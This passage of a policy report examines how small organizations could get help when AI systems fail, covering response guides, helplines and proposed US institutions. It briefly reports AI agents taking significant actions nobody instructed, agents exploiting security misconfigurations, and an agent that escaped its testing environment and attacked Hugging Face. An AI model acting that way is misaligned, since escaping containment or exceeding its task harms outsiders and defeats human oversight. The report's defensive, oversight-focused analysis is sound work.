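A warning about an AI failure has no patch or address to name, and it may have to go out before anyone has reproduced the fault. If all 300 clinics spent an hour telephoning patients, a false alarm would waste 300 hours of staff time, but the calls would be worth those hours if they prevented several cases of pneumonia. The product developer has the customer list. Without it, a service could only publish the warning or send it through a body such as Health-ISAC, which would probably miss many of the smallest clinics.

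Recovery after a break-in means restoring clean copies and watching them closely. For AI, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends returning to a trusted version, testing it against set thresholds, bringing functions back in stages and having leaders approve the key steps. At the clinic, the office manager can decide when to switch the assistant back on, but she has to rely on someone else's tests.

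Computer security has well-established rules for notifying the people affected, including data breach laws in all 50 US states. Those laws apply when personal information leaks, and none leaked when the assistant recommended breakfast. The coalition's advice on communication during recovery concerns "affected users," which would leave out the father. Finding others like him requires matching the product developer's conversations with the clinic's appointments, which neither company can do alone. The clinic should call the people affected, because patients know it and its doctors can answer their questions.

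The coalition suggests holding a review within one or two weeks of the end of an incident to look for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame. For AI, the most useful thing a review can produce is the question that led to the failure, which the developer can add to the tests it runs before every update. The service would compare reports from many places.

### Guides for organizations that already have a team

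Several guides to this work exist, but few suit an organization without specialists. The coalition's framework has separate reading lists for security chiefs, engineers, incident responders, compliance staff and project managers. Its model response team includes machine learning engineers, data scientists, security analysts, lawyers and communications staff, who are supposed to rehearse every quarter. The framework's introduction lists bias and harmful answers as incidents, but all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data and prompt injection.

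Japan's book comes closest to acknowledging small organizations. It cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized Japanese firms had prepared for a security emergency, and says that one person who looks after both IT and AI can use the book to make improvements "within a realistic scope." But the book is conceptual and leaves detailed procedures to later publications.

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, released its guidebook in 2024. Brennen, who works there, presents it as a way to extend ordinary security response to AI, so readers need to have an ordinary response process already. It covers failures with no attacker. Its nine topics for a policy include who makes decisions, how to handle affected data and when to keep watching a faulty system instead of stopping it. In-Q-Tel also runs 60-minute role-playing exercises about AI failures,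 a format that a small office could copy.

CISA's AI playbook of January 2025 is narrower. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. Raunak and Cihon took their definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from it, and that definition covers only cases where someone acts without lawful authority. A town office might get more from the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template in which a public agency fills in its own name, but the plan's five phases are written for an incident response team.

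| Guide | Intended readers | What they need already |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI, October 2025 | Security, engineering and compliance staff | A response team with AI specialists, and detailed logs |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan), January 2026 | Executives, response teams and policymakers; also small firms' IT staff | Someone responsible for IT, and an existing response process |
| In-Q-Tel guidebook, 2024 | Practitioners, including in the US government | A security response plan to extend |
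| CISA playbook, January 2025 | Security staff at AI developers and deployers | Someone who can recognize and describe an attack |
| City of San José | Public agencies | A response team |

NIST plans to update its computer security guidance for attacks on AI and to produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction. This work could fill some of the gaps. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had asked NIST to make sure that response teams' standards, practices and equipment cover AI, including the "fly-away kits" that responders carry to a site. At the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended, Raunak and Cihon asked whether existing guidance is enough and whether the resulting incidents are any different. The future work that NIST listed in November includes resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, but no equivalent for small deployers.

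### The ten US practices

On October 16, 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip and similar cases, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for control incidents, in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed:

- **Prepare:** (1) build technical controls; (2) get the organization and its staff ready to respond
- **Detect:** (3) monitor for unexpected activity; (4) check and secure the monitors themselves
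- **Respond:** (5) collect, retain and analyze evidence; (6) limit and shut down the unwanted activity
- **Recover:** (7) verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents
- **Report:** (8) coordinate with affected parties; (9) notify the government; (10) share information publicly

The practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) are mainly for developers whose agents work on long tasks with little supervision. gHale says they particularly concern unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA add that they may also apply to deployers of such agents.

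The specific advice on preparation is that developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, state the task's limits clearly and, where possible, let the agent connect only to approved addresses. A strict list of approved addresses would have ruled out Anthropic's exercise, because it sent a model to randomly selected real webpages. Developers should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings.

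Under the second practice, developers should also set up channels for third parties to report control incidents and send information. An outsider could then start the response instead of waiting for the developer to notice. But the outsider has to know which developer to contact, and the message in Philadelphia gave no sign that software had written it. Even an officer who suspected an AI agent would have had to try one company after another. A shared address that forwarded reports to all the large developers would work better, because each could search its own logs for the website and the time.

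The evidence is also divided between the developer and the outsider. The fifth practice covers what the developer collects, which would include the record of the agent's actions. The outsider has the message, the time it arrived and perhaps the network address it came from. The Philadelphia police could not have found the tip in their records if the website had deleted its spam every month. Somebody therefore has to ask outsiders to keep their records too, and a response service could do that.

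Of the three reporting practices, coordinating with affected parties helps an individual victim most, because it can stop or repair a particular harm. Notifying the government lets an authority compare incidents across companies. Neither helps people whom the developer has failed to identify as affected. Public disclosure may be the only way to reach them, but it has to be specific. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organizations its models had affected, so those organizations' users and customers could not recognize the incidents.

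Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed." Parnes works in the security industry, which has help to sell to those victims, but the complaint is accurate in one respect. The ten practices direct the organization that runs the agent, even where they concern outsiders, and none gives steps for an organization that the agent harms.

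The criticism is less convincing when applied to this document, which the agencies wrote for developers. An organization whose computers an agent has broken into can also follow ordinary security guidance, because it has to fix the same vulnerability and replace the same passwords whether the intruder was a person or a program. The gap is widest for outsiders who suffer no break-in, such as a charity that receives invented pleas for help, and for those with no staff able to follow security guidance. They need separate, much shorter instructions.

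### A minimum specification

Someone has to perform every function in the table. The last column shows the part of each that a small deployer can do alone in the first hour.

| Function | What must exist somewhere | Who has the access | The small deployer's first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | One contact point, open to users and affected outsiders, that requires no diagnosis | Anyone | Write down what happened, when and in which product |
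| Triage | Someone to judge the danger, with specialists to call | Deployer and product developer | List the people at risk in the next day or two |
| Containment | Advice at any hour, and a way to return to an earlier version | Deployer for switching off; developers for the rest | Switch the system off and use the backup method |
| Evidence | Logs that last longer than incidents usually go unnoticed | Mostly the developers | Save screenshots and ask the product developer in writing to preserve its records |
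| Reproduction | Repeated tests on the affected version, with an outside check of the results | Product developer | Nothing reliable |
| Reaching the developer | Named contacts at the product and model developers | Coordinator | Report to the product developer and send the service a copy |
| Warning others | A customer list, and someone with authority to warn before the cause is certain | Product developer | Let the service share the report without names |
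| Recovery and notice | A tested correction, and a way to match conversations with the people affected | Deployer and product developer together | Phone those in most urgent danger |
| Learning | A place that compares reports from many deployers | The service | Note the question to ask again after each update |

The hour is realistic for a small office. If eight patients are due the next day and each call takes four minutes, the office manager spends about half an hour calling them. She has the other half to switch off the assistant, save the screenshot and send one email to both the product developer and the service. She can do all this without knowing why the assistant was wrong, but she needs the support number and the instructions for switching it off on paper beforehand.

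Even with a free week, she could not test the version that gave the advice or warn the other 299 clinics.

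## How could help reach organizations with no experts of their own?

The office manager needs somebody from outside to test the assistant and alert the other clinics. Small organizations already get outside help with computer security from helplines, students, volunteers, regional advisers and IT contractors. Nearly all of these services deal with attacks, but they show how a case can reach an expert and where it tends to get stuck.

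### Helplines

Access Now, a nonprofit that defends digital rights, runs a free helpline for activists, journalists and other civil society groups. Each email opens a numbered case and alerts all the handlers. If nobody has replied after 60 minutes, the shift leaders are notified, and after 90 minutes the helpline's director is too, according to Access Now's *Acknowledging report*. People who email should get a reply within two hours, in one of nine languages.

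Staff then check that the caller qualifies. Under Access Now's *Helpline Terms of Service* (2025), they can turn away anyone under 18, anyone in political office and anyone outside civil society. Access Now's *Digital Security Helpline* reports 3,709 requests in 2023, about ten a day, and 82% of the cases concerned incidents already under way. Handlers can refer a case to trusted partners or take it up with a technology company, but this doesn't always work. *Strengthening civil society's defenses* (2021), Access Now's review of the first 10,000 cases, includes among its lessons that the companies controlling the infrastructure are "leaving us in the dark."

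Demand can also exceed what a small expert team can handle. Amnesty International's Security Lab, which examines phones for spyware, temporarily stopped accepting forensic requests from the public in April 2025 because it lacked capacity, according to a notice on Amnesty's *Support against digital attacks* (2024).

Australia has a general hotline and a service for small firms. The general hotline gives free technical advice at all hours and answered over 42,500 calls in the year to June 2025 (Australian Department of Defence, *Annual Cyber Threat Report highlights persistent threat to individuals*, 2025). The Small Business Cyber Resilience Service opened in October 2024 for firms with 19 or fewer employees. IDCARE, a charity, runs it with A$11.1 million from the federal government. According to the Small Business Cyber Resilience Service (2024), firms can phone on weekdays or fill in an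 online form, and staff can repair a compromised device, stay with the case and arrange mental health support.

IDCARE's *$11.2 million boost for Small Business Cyber Resilience Service* reports that Australia has 2.5 million small businesses. The grant comes to less than A$5 per business, so the service can only cope if few call. IDCARE also says that in most incidents the owners do not know how the attacker got in. A helpline for AI failures would get similar calls, from people who can describe what went wrong but don't know the cause.

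Scotland's incident helpline shows how a small service can use other organizations' experts. A nonprofit, the Cyber and Fraud Centre, runs it with the police and the Scottish government. Helpline staff find out what has happened and refer the caller to a security company such as NCC Group, which helps for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Calls to Incident Response Helpline Double in a Year* reports that calls rose from 123 in 2022/23 to 263 the next year. Tarre (2026), in *Cyber centre Scotland delivers £3 million support boost*, reports that the center gave more than £500,000 of direct help to organizations under attack, including more than 50 small businesses. That sum appears to be the value of the help, so it doesn't show how much damage the callers avoided.

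### Students and volunteers

In a university cybersecurity clinic, supervised students advise local organizations for free. Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026) counts 56 clinics that helped 713 organizations in 2025, or about 13 each. The network had grown to 60 clinics in eight countries by July 2026, according to Dakota State University (2026). The university received $1 million from Google's charitable arm to start its own clinic.

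Helping one organization takes many hours. Wagner (2025) describes a program in which each student spends 12 hours on training and 38 on assessing a client, writing the report and presenting it. In the program's first results, 26 students served eight clients. If every student put in the full 38 hours, clients received an average of more than 120 hours of work each, which few small organizations could afford to buy.

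Students mostly help clients prepare for incidents. George Mason University's *Partner with the TEACH Cybersecurity + AI Clinic* tells clients to fill in an interest form and wait for the next semester. The clinic's students never log in to a client's computers or handle sensitive data. This makes the clinic safe to invite in, but it can't help a client who needs an immediate response to an incident.

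Several clinics have begun to cover AI. George Mason's students review how a client uses AI or wants to use it, and point out the risks. DePaul University's *Nonprofit risk assessment* lists AI governance among the subjects it advises on. Claremont's center ran its first summer program on AI risk assessments in 2026, for "real or simulated organizations" (ICDC (2026)), so the number of real clients is unclear. None of the three advertises help during an AI failure. Still, a student reviewing a medical office's booking assistant could find out how to turn it off, write down the support number and ask how the office would take bookings without the assistant.

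CyberPeace Builders connects nonprofits with volunteers from companies. After an assessment of the nonprofit's security, volunteers choose missions that usually take one to four hours, according to MIT Solve's *CyberPeace Builders*. Paris Peace Forum's *CyberPeace Builders* reports more than 1,300 volunteers, 450 nonprofits, 1,150 missions and 2,000 hours since October 2021. That is less than one mission per volunteer and about four and a half hours of help per nonprofit. This suggests that the program has plenty of willing experts, and that the harder job is turning a nonprofit's problem into a task that a volunteer who doesn't know the organization can finish in a few hours.

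Some US states have volunteer corps for emergencies. Michigan founded one in 2013 but at first could deploy it only after the governor declared a state of emergency, and a governor would not declare one because a clinic's AI assistant failed. A 2017 law let the volunteers help towns, schools, nonprofits and businesses with smaller incidents. Ohio created a similar reserve in 2019 under the head of its National Guard.

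### Regional advisers and contractors

England and Wales have nine regional Cyber Resilience Centres. The police lead them, and the Home Office, police forces and private companies fund them, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Resilience Centres*. CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) puts their membership at 33,764 organizations, 46% of them businesses with fewer than ten workers. CyberSmart sells security certification and works with the centers, but these numbers come from the centers' own report.

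Members mostly get advice. From April to June 2026, students attached to the centers carried out assessments and similar work for 29 small and medium-sized firms, fewer than one firm per thousand members. Another 318 firms sent people to online awareness sessions.

Many small firms already pay a contractor to run their computers. In its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the UK technology department (DSIT) found that 44% of businesses with fewer than ten workers had an outside provider for cybersecurity, up from 39% a year earlier. When asked where they got information on cybersecurity, 27% of businesses named outside consultants or IT providers, and 1% named the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike a helpline, a contractor also has the passwords and knows the office.

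Contractors can also refer their clients to other help. CyberSmart describes one contractor, FOS.net, that had the centers' students assess its own business and then referred nine customers for the same assessments. But a mistake or break-in at one contractor can affect all its clients. In July 2021 criminals attacked businesses through Kaseya software that contractors use to manage customers' machines. Kaseya estimated that the attack affected 800 to 1,500 businesses.

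A contractor's agreement may not cover an AI product that the office manager bought. The contractor can check the clinic's computers, but he cannot see the product developer's logs or test its model. He may also have had no instructions about AI. DSIT found that only 24% of UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI had any security practices for managing its risks.

| Channel | How a case enters | How it ends | Who is still missed |
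|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now's helpline | Email, then vetting | Advice, or referral to a partner or technology company | Shops, town offices, anyone under 18 |
| Australia's small business service | Phone on weekdays, or online form | Repaired device, continuing support, referrals | Firms with 20 or more employees |
| Scotland's helpline | Phone | Free help from a security company | Owners who have not noticed an incident |
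| University clinics | Form, before the semester starts | Written report, policies or training | Anyone with an emergency |
| CyberPeace Builders | Assessment, then a request for volunteers | One short task at a time | Businesses and town offices |
| UK regional centers | Registration, often through a trade body or large customer | Advice, occasionally a student assessment | Firms that no partner organization reaches |
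| Contractors | Call from a paying client | Repair of whatever the contract covers | More than half of the smallest firms |

The published results are almost all counts of calls, members, students and hours, which show that people use these services but not that the help reduces harm. University clinics could test this fairly cheaply because they have a limited number of places each semester. They could choose among equally suitable applicants by lottery, then compare the accepted and rejected applicants a year later.

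### One failure, without and with a service

Suppose a clinic with twelve staff uses an AI assistant to text patients their preparation instructions. The product developer installs an update on a Thursday night. From Friday, the assistant texts patients due for sedation that they may eat a light breakfast. At 8:40 on Monday, a nurse asks a patient when he last ate, and he shows her the text. By then the assistant has sent 46 texts, 18 of them to patients who must fast.

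**Without a service**, the nurse postpones the procedure and tells the office manager, who assumes the mistake happened only once. The manager phones the supplier's support line and gets a ticket number, but the assistant keeps sending texts. At ten o'clock, a second patient arrives who has eaten. The manager cancels the subscription, which is the only way she knows to stop the assistant, and loses access to the list of sent messages. The receptionists start giving instructions by phone, partly from memory.

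That afternoon the clinic's IT contractor checks the computers and correctly finds no intruder, but that doesn't help the staff. Nobody can tell who received the wrong text, so they call all 140 patients booked for the next two weeks. At four minutes a call, this takes more than nine hours. They begin with Tuesday's patients, so they probably reach everyone in time. Nobody checks whether the clinic has to report the event, because nobody knows whom to ask.

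On Wednesday the support desk replies that it could not reproduce the problem. On Thursday, after more complaints, the supplier corrects the texts without announcing it. The manager subscribes again, sends herself one test message, sees the right instructions and resumes using the service. The supplier has not warned its other customers, whose patients' safety has depended on a nurse asking the right question.

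Now suppose a helpline for AI failures exists and has distributed a one-page checklist through suppliers and medical associations. The manager filled in her copy months ago. On Monday morning she switches off the texts but keeps the account open. Receptionists phone patients and read from a sheet that a doctor has approved. In less than an hour, the manager has also downloaded the sent messages, photographed the settings page and sent one email to both the supplier and the helpline.

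A nurse then reads all 46 texts, since an assistant that gave wrong instructions about fasting may also have given wrong instructions about blood thinners. She finds only the fasting error, and the staff call the 18 patients in 72 minutes, starting with those due soonest. Meanwhile, the helpline phones a named engineer at the supplier and asks the company to keep Friday's version and its logs. A lawyer on the helpline's list checks the clinic's contract and the local rules on patient safety. AI laws are unlikely to require a report, but privacy law could matter if any texts went to the wrong person.

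The supplier warns all its customers on Tuesday, before it is certain of the cause. Later that week it runs the old and new versions on the same appointments and finds that the update mixed up two sets of instructions. An engineer working with the helpline reviews the tests. The clinic's doctors agree to resume the following Monday, with fixed texts they have approved.

| When | Step | One-page checklist or expert? |
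|---|---|---|
| First hour | Stop the assistant without closing the account | Checklist |
| First hour | Switch to people and approved printed instructions | Checklist |
| First hour | Save messages and settings | Checklist |
| First day | Find and call affected patients | Checklist, plus the clinic's own doctors for medical decisions |
| First day | Reach the supplier | Checklist; an expert if the supplier does not respond |
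| First day | Check legal duties | Expert: a lawyer |
| First week | Confirm the cause | Expert: the supplier's engineers, with an outside reviewer |
| First week | Warn other customers | Expert: a coordinator working with the supplier |
| First week | Decide whether to resume | Expert to judge the tests; the clinic's doctors to decide |

In this example, the checklist saves the clinic about eight hours of phone calls, even if nobody answers the helpline. The experts mainly help the supplier's other customers, who hear about the fault on Tuesday. The supplier has to cooperate for those customers to be told, because the helpline has no customer list.

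An untested checklist may not help much either. DSIT found in interviews that most organizations had some sort of incident plan but few had tested one thoroughly. The manager could test her checklist in ten minutes by switching off the assistant on a quiet afternoon. She should do this before relying on the checklist, because the supplier may have moved the off switch.

### Users and affected outsiders

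The clinic at least has an account and a support number. Users and affected outsiders have neither, so they need a contact point open to the public.

People use public helplines that are meant for them. According to Better Internet for Kids' *2025 recap in figures* (2026), European helplines for young people handled more than 57,000 contacts in 2025, and teenagers were the largest group of users. Access Now's helpline would have turned away most of those teenagers. In Scotland, the Cyber and Fraud Centre's service for individuals helped more than 700 fraud victims, and Tarre reports that it prevented or recovered over £1.6 million in losses.

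Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline 2025* records 3,012 incidents reported to its helpline, which serves Pakistan and also handles abuse made with AI. The helpline's experience shows that a referral can achieve little. The foundation referred 79% of its cyber harassment cases to the national investigation agency. But Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline Crosses 3,000 Complaints in 2025* (2026) explains that only 51% of these cases came from cities where the agency had an office, and many victims had to travel long distances. The foundation's own legal team therefore took on 143 cases and went with some victims to court or to the agency.

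An AI helpline would have a similar problem if it only told callers to contact the developer. Someone with enough standing to get an answer has to question the developer. The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a partial model. It lets national authorities name expert organizations as "trusted flaggers," and online platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content. Hungary's Internet Hotline, run by the country's media authority (NMHH), had this status for all of 2025. NMHH's *Internet Hotline Annual Report 2025* (2025) says platforms gave the hotline's reports greater priority and handled them more effectively.

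Wrong medical advice from a booking assistant is usually not illegal content, so the status would not cover it. A similar arrangement for AI would have to give the helpline a right to a reply by a set date. The helpline should also be able to have records preserved and ask whether other people received the same answer. People in the EU can already request their personal data and normally receive it within a month. The daughter in the earlier example might get a copy of her conversation this way, but a month is too long if other patients are still getting the same advice.

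Users and outsiders also need their own caseworker. The clinic may want to limit what it admits, while the injured father wants to know what happened and perhaps to claim compensation, so one person cannot advise both. If the helpline is too small to assign separate caseworkers, it should refer the father to a patients' organization or legal aid office and, with the necessary permissions, pass on the technical facts.

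An injured patient must also be free to use the facts he is given. Access Now's terms forbid the people it helps from describing its technical advice in public, including in legal filings, without written consent. Publicity could endanger a helpline that protects activists from governments, but a similar rule for help with AI failures would stop the patient from using the best evidence he is likely to get.

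### Organizations that never call

The organizations that most need a helpline may neither know they have a problem nor be confident enough to ask for help. DSIT found that only 40% of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Among charities with incomes below £100,000, the share that had looked for outside guidance fell from 32% to 21% in a year.

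Scotland's 263 calls suggest the same thing. DSIT estimates that 612,000 UK businesses experienced a breach or attack in a year. Scotland has about a twelfth of the UK's population, which suggests roughly 50,000 of those businesses were there. Most of them probably didn't need a helpline, since most attacks are phishing emails and the median business put the cost of its worst one at zero. Even so, 263 calls is very few. Making a service free isn't enough, as the experience of the towns' sharing center, MS-ISAC, also suggests.

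In Infosecurity Magazine's *CyCOS Project Expands to Support UK SMEs as CIISec Takes Over*, Steven Furnell, a researcher who works with small firms, says many people recognize the problem but "don't feel empowered" to act. Owners may be more willing to listen to somebody they already deal with. The UK's regional centers have tried to reach them through banks, accountants, charities and large customers. L'Oréal, for example, offered security training to more than 7,000 hair salons through the managers who visit them. More than 1,300 care businesses joined a center after a series of online seminars.

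CyberSmart reports that 23% of respondents to the centers' supply-chain campaigns went on to register. That is encouraging, but the figure excludes firms that never responded, and registering doesn't make a firm safer. The randomized Heartbleed experiment provides better evidence. Direct warnings led more server operators to begin repairs, though most still did not. Sparke Helmore's *Cyber security an evergrowing issue* reports that Australia's cyber agency warned organizations of possible malicious activity more than 1,700 times in 2024–25, 83% more than the year before. An organization that would never phone the agency can still get such a warning, though it may not act on it.

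Default settings protect people who do nothing. In 2021 Google turned on two-step login for more than 150 million users who had not asked for it, and later reported a 50% drop in compromised accounts among them. Google measured this drop itself and without a control group, but the effect is large. By comparison, after years of official advice, 43% of the smallest UK businesses require two-step login.

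A supplier could use defaults in the same way for an AI assistant. It could keep the previous version ready, save messages for several months and display a switch that turns the assistant off without closing the account. It could also use fixed texts for instructions that could injure somebody, unless the customer chooses otherwise. Every clinic would get these protections, even if it never read a guide.

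Suppliers can also get warnings to more of the people who need them than a helpline can. An email may go to whoever paid the first bill, but staff would see a notice on the screen where they manage appointments. The product could hold back all preparation texts until someone at the clinic confirmed reading the notice. If 240 of 300 clinics confirmed within two hours, the supplier would have 60 left to phone, which is about four hours of calls for one person.

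This answers much of the objection for faults in shared products. Once one clinic notices a fault and calls the supplier, the supplier can protect the other 299, which would never have called. It doesn't help when only one organization has the fault, for instance because a charity has rewritten its chatbot's instructions. No other customer will report that fault, and the supplier may not see it. The charity's contractor or a visiting adviser probably has the best chance of finding it, by asking the chatbot a few of the clients' most common questions.

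## Should a new body do this, or existing teams and suppliers?

A contractor who finds a fault in a charity's chatbot can fix that chatbot, but somebody else has to test the product behind it and warn other customers. Four kinds of organization could do this: a new national center for AI failures, an information-sharing center for the AI industry, the response teams and sector centers that already exist, or the suppliers, if the law required them to support customers when a product fails.

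Five requirements help to compare a new body with existing teams and suppliers. Whoever does the work needs access to the developer's logs and earlier versions, because the cause of a failure usually lies there. They also need enough independence to contradict the developer, and they have to reach small deployers, act within hours, and cover harms that involve no break-in, such as the wrong fasting advice.

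### Four designs

A new national center could decide what counts as a case. It could take calls from patients as well as clinics, treat a wrong answer as an incident even without an attack, and employ nurses and benefits lawyers alongside engineers. Its closest model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States and has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975. The board invites the manufacturer and the airline to lend experts who know the aircraft, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and determines the cause itself. An AI center with similar powers could see a developer's logs without relying on the developer to share them voluntarily. But the board often takes a year or more to investigate a crash, and a new center would first have to hire staff, build contacts and get people to call it.

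The main argument for an AI sharing center is that only a few companies build the leading models. If one of them finds that its agents can escape a test environment, the others can check their own agents the same afternoon. Developers also see things that victims can't. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites an attack that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring, in which humans did little more than supervise the AI. However, clinics would not be members, and developers would probably help run the center, which would make it hard for the center to announce that one of them had ignored a complaint.

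Response teams and sector centers already have duty staff, confidentiality rules and contacts at many suppliers. If they handled both attacks and malfunctions, callers wouldn't have to work out whether they had been attacked, and the team could start before anyone knew the cause. Many teams would currently drop a case once they ruled out an attacker, so their rules and training would have to change.

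Imposing duties on suppliers would give the work to the companies that have the information. A product developer can read its logs, restore the previous version and message all its customers in an afternoon. The law could require it to answer reports of injury within a day, preserve the records and warn everyone who uses the same version. But a supplier judging its own product is not independent, and the father who developed pneumonia is not its customer. Some product developers are also too small to have someone answer the phone at night.

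| Test | New national center | AI sharing center | Existing teams and sector centers | Duties on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to developer's data | Good, if the law lets it demand records | Good, if members volunteer it | By request | Best, though product and model developers each hold only part |
| Independence from developer | Strong | Weak | Usually strong, less so where suppliers are members | None |
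| Reach to small deployers | Poor at first | Indirect | Uneven | Every customer, but not outsiders |
| Speed | Slow to set up | Fast among members | Fast where staff are on duty | Fastest, once the supplier accepts that there is a fault |
| Harms without a break-in | As broad as its founders choose | Outside the current US plan | Mostly excluded today | Whatever the law or contract specifies |

The organizations with the best access to the evidence are the least independent. The safety board solved that problem by using the manufacturer's experts but making the final judgment itself. An existing response team could do the same if a law let it demand records, so this doesn't require a new institution.

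### What the US government has set up

The AI sharing center has moved slowly. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first such center for a technology instead of a sector. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then in charge of cybersecurity at CISA, called it "a pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still discussing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and they wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. A private group called AI-ISAC already existed by April 2024, when the podcast Redefining CyberSecurity interviewed its director.

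It is unclear how far the memo has progressed since February. Neither the June 2026 executive order on AI security nor the announcement that followed it in July mentions the center. If it opens as planned, AI companies would probably share information about threats with each other and brief the government, which would then alert businesses and infrastructure operators. Small deployers might receive some of those alerts, such as one about a new kind of AI-written phishing email, but they probably wouldn't hear about an assistant that recommends breakfast.

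The government moved much faster on a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities than on the sharing center. The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form the clearinghouse with voluntary participation from the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to keep organizations from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which repairs come first. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle in July, six weeks after the order, and said it relied on the government's existing authorities and resources. The sharing center was still a memo more than six months after the Action Plan. The comparison favors building on what exists, although the launch announcement doesn't show that the clearinghouse works.

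Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would run the initiative day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's programs. Small deployers are not among the initiative's named partners. They could benefit indirectly if their router's maker released a fix sooner and somebody installed it.

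Another clause of the June order, more relevant to small organizations, tells CISA to make security tools, in some cases including advanced AI models, easier to obtain for state and local authorities and for infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities." A town office fits that description, a two-doctor clinic might, and a shop or charity probably doesn't. The tools are for defending networks, and somebody in the town office would have to run them.

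On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It has commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability," according to Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

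At a November 12 meeting, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, vice chair of the Trump AI task force, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks against them without legal consequences, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

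Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers and public interest groups, among others. But the work it has announced concerns developers and critical infrastructure, not direct help for users. The FTC's role may offer a way to help users, since the agency already takes complaints from the public about businesses, though it does not resolve individual cases.

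In June Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, said the agency would have "a foot in every single one" of the government's AI security jobs. Four months later it had no visible part in the White House's AI task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

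CISA, the existing national agency, may also lack the staff to handle AI failures. It has lost more than a thousand employees, including experts in AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, puts the loss at a third of the staff and says the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million. Companies have found it harder to know whom at CISA to share information with, according to an industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (Doubleday, 2026) reports that in late November the White House said it was reorganizing its cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up.

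Some advocates want to strengthen CISA's role. In August the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI to the 16 sectors the government treats as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for cyberthreats. It argues that many other sectors now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once. The designation brings federal help, often free, including threat intelligence and incident response (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). A former Homeland Security official told Johnson to expect a fight among agencies over who would lead.

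The proposal would do little directly for small deployers. It defines the AI sector as organizations and technologies whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems, which would exclude a clinic because its primary purpose is medicine. Health care is already one of the 16 sectors, but the clinic still has no one to call about fasting advice.

### A dedicated center or the existing ones?

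*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, written for the technology industry's sharing center, IT-ISAC, objects to the AI-ISAC proposal. It argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has built a separate center for phishing or custom malware. In its view, a center is useful because it looks at all the threats its members face and tells them which to deal with first, and the sector centers know how an attack is likely to unfold in their industry. The paper adds that if the government has intelligence about AI threats, it can already send it through trusted channels.

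The worry about duplication is reasonable, even though the author represents an organization that a new center would compete with. EuroCERT struggled partly because national teams saw it as a rival, and a bank's security staff would gain little from reading the same warning twice.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. By contrast, these participants ranked "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. The reasoning is that a few private companies develop the most advanced AI, and none of them can handle hostile governments alone. Responders also need plans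 that fit AI supply chains, which ordinary playbooks may not.

These rankings are informed opinion and do not measure results. Employees of companies that sell AI security services helped write the agenda, but the conflicts they disclose mainly concern testing, auditing and monitoring. RAND, the research institute that employs several of the other writers, also had independent reviewers look for bias. More importantly, a dedicated system doesn't have to be a new organization. IT-ISAC could run a restricted channel for AI developers, which would meet much of the need that Gekker and colleagues describe without creating a competitor.

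A separate channel is easiest to justify for control incidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another developer could learn from how the agent got out and which safeguards missed it, while a hospital's security team would mostly need to know what to block.

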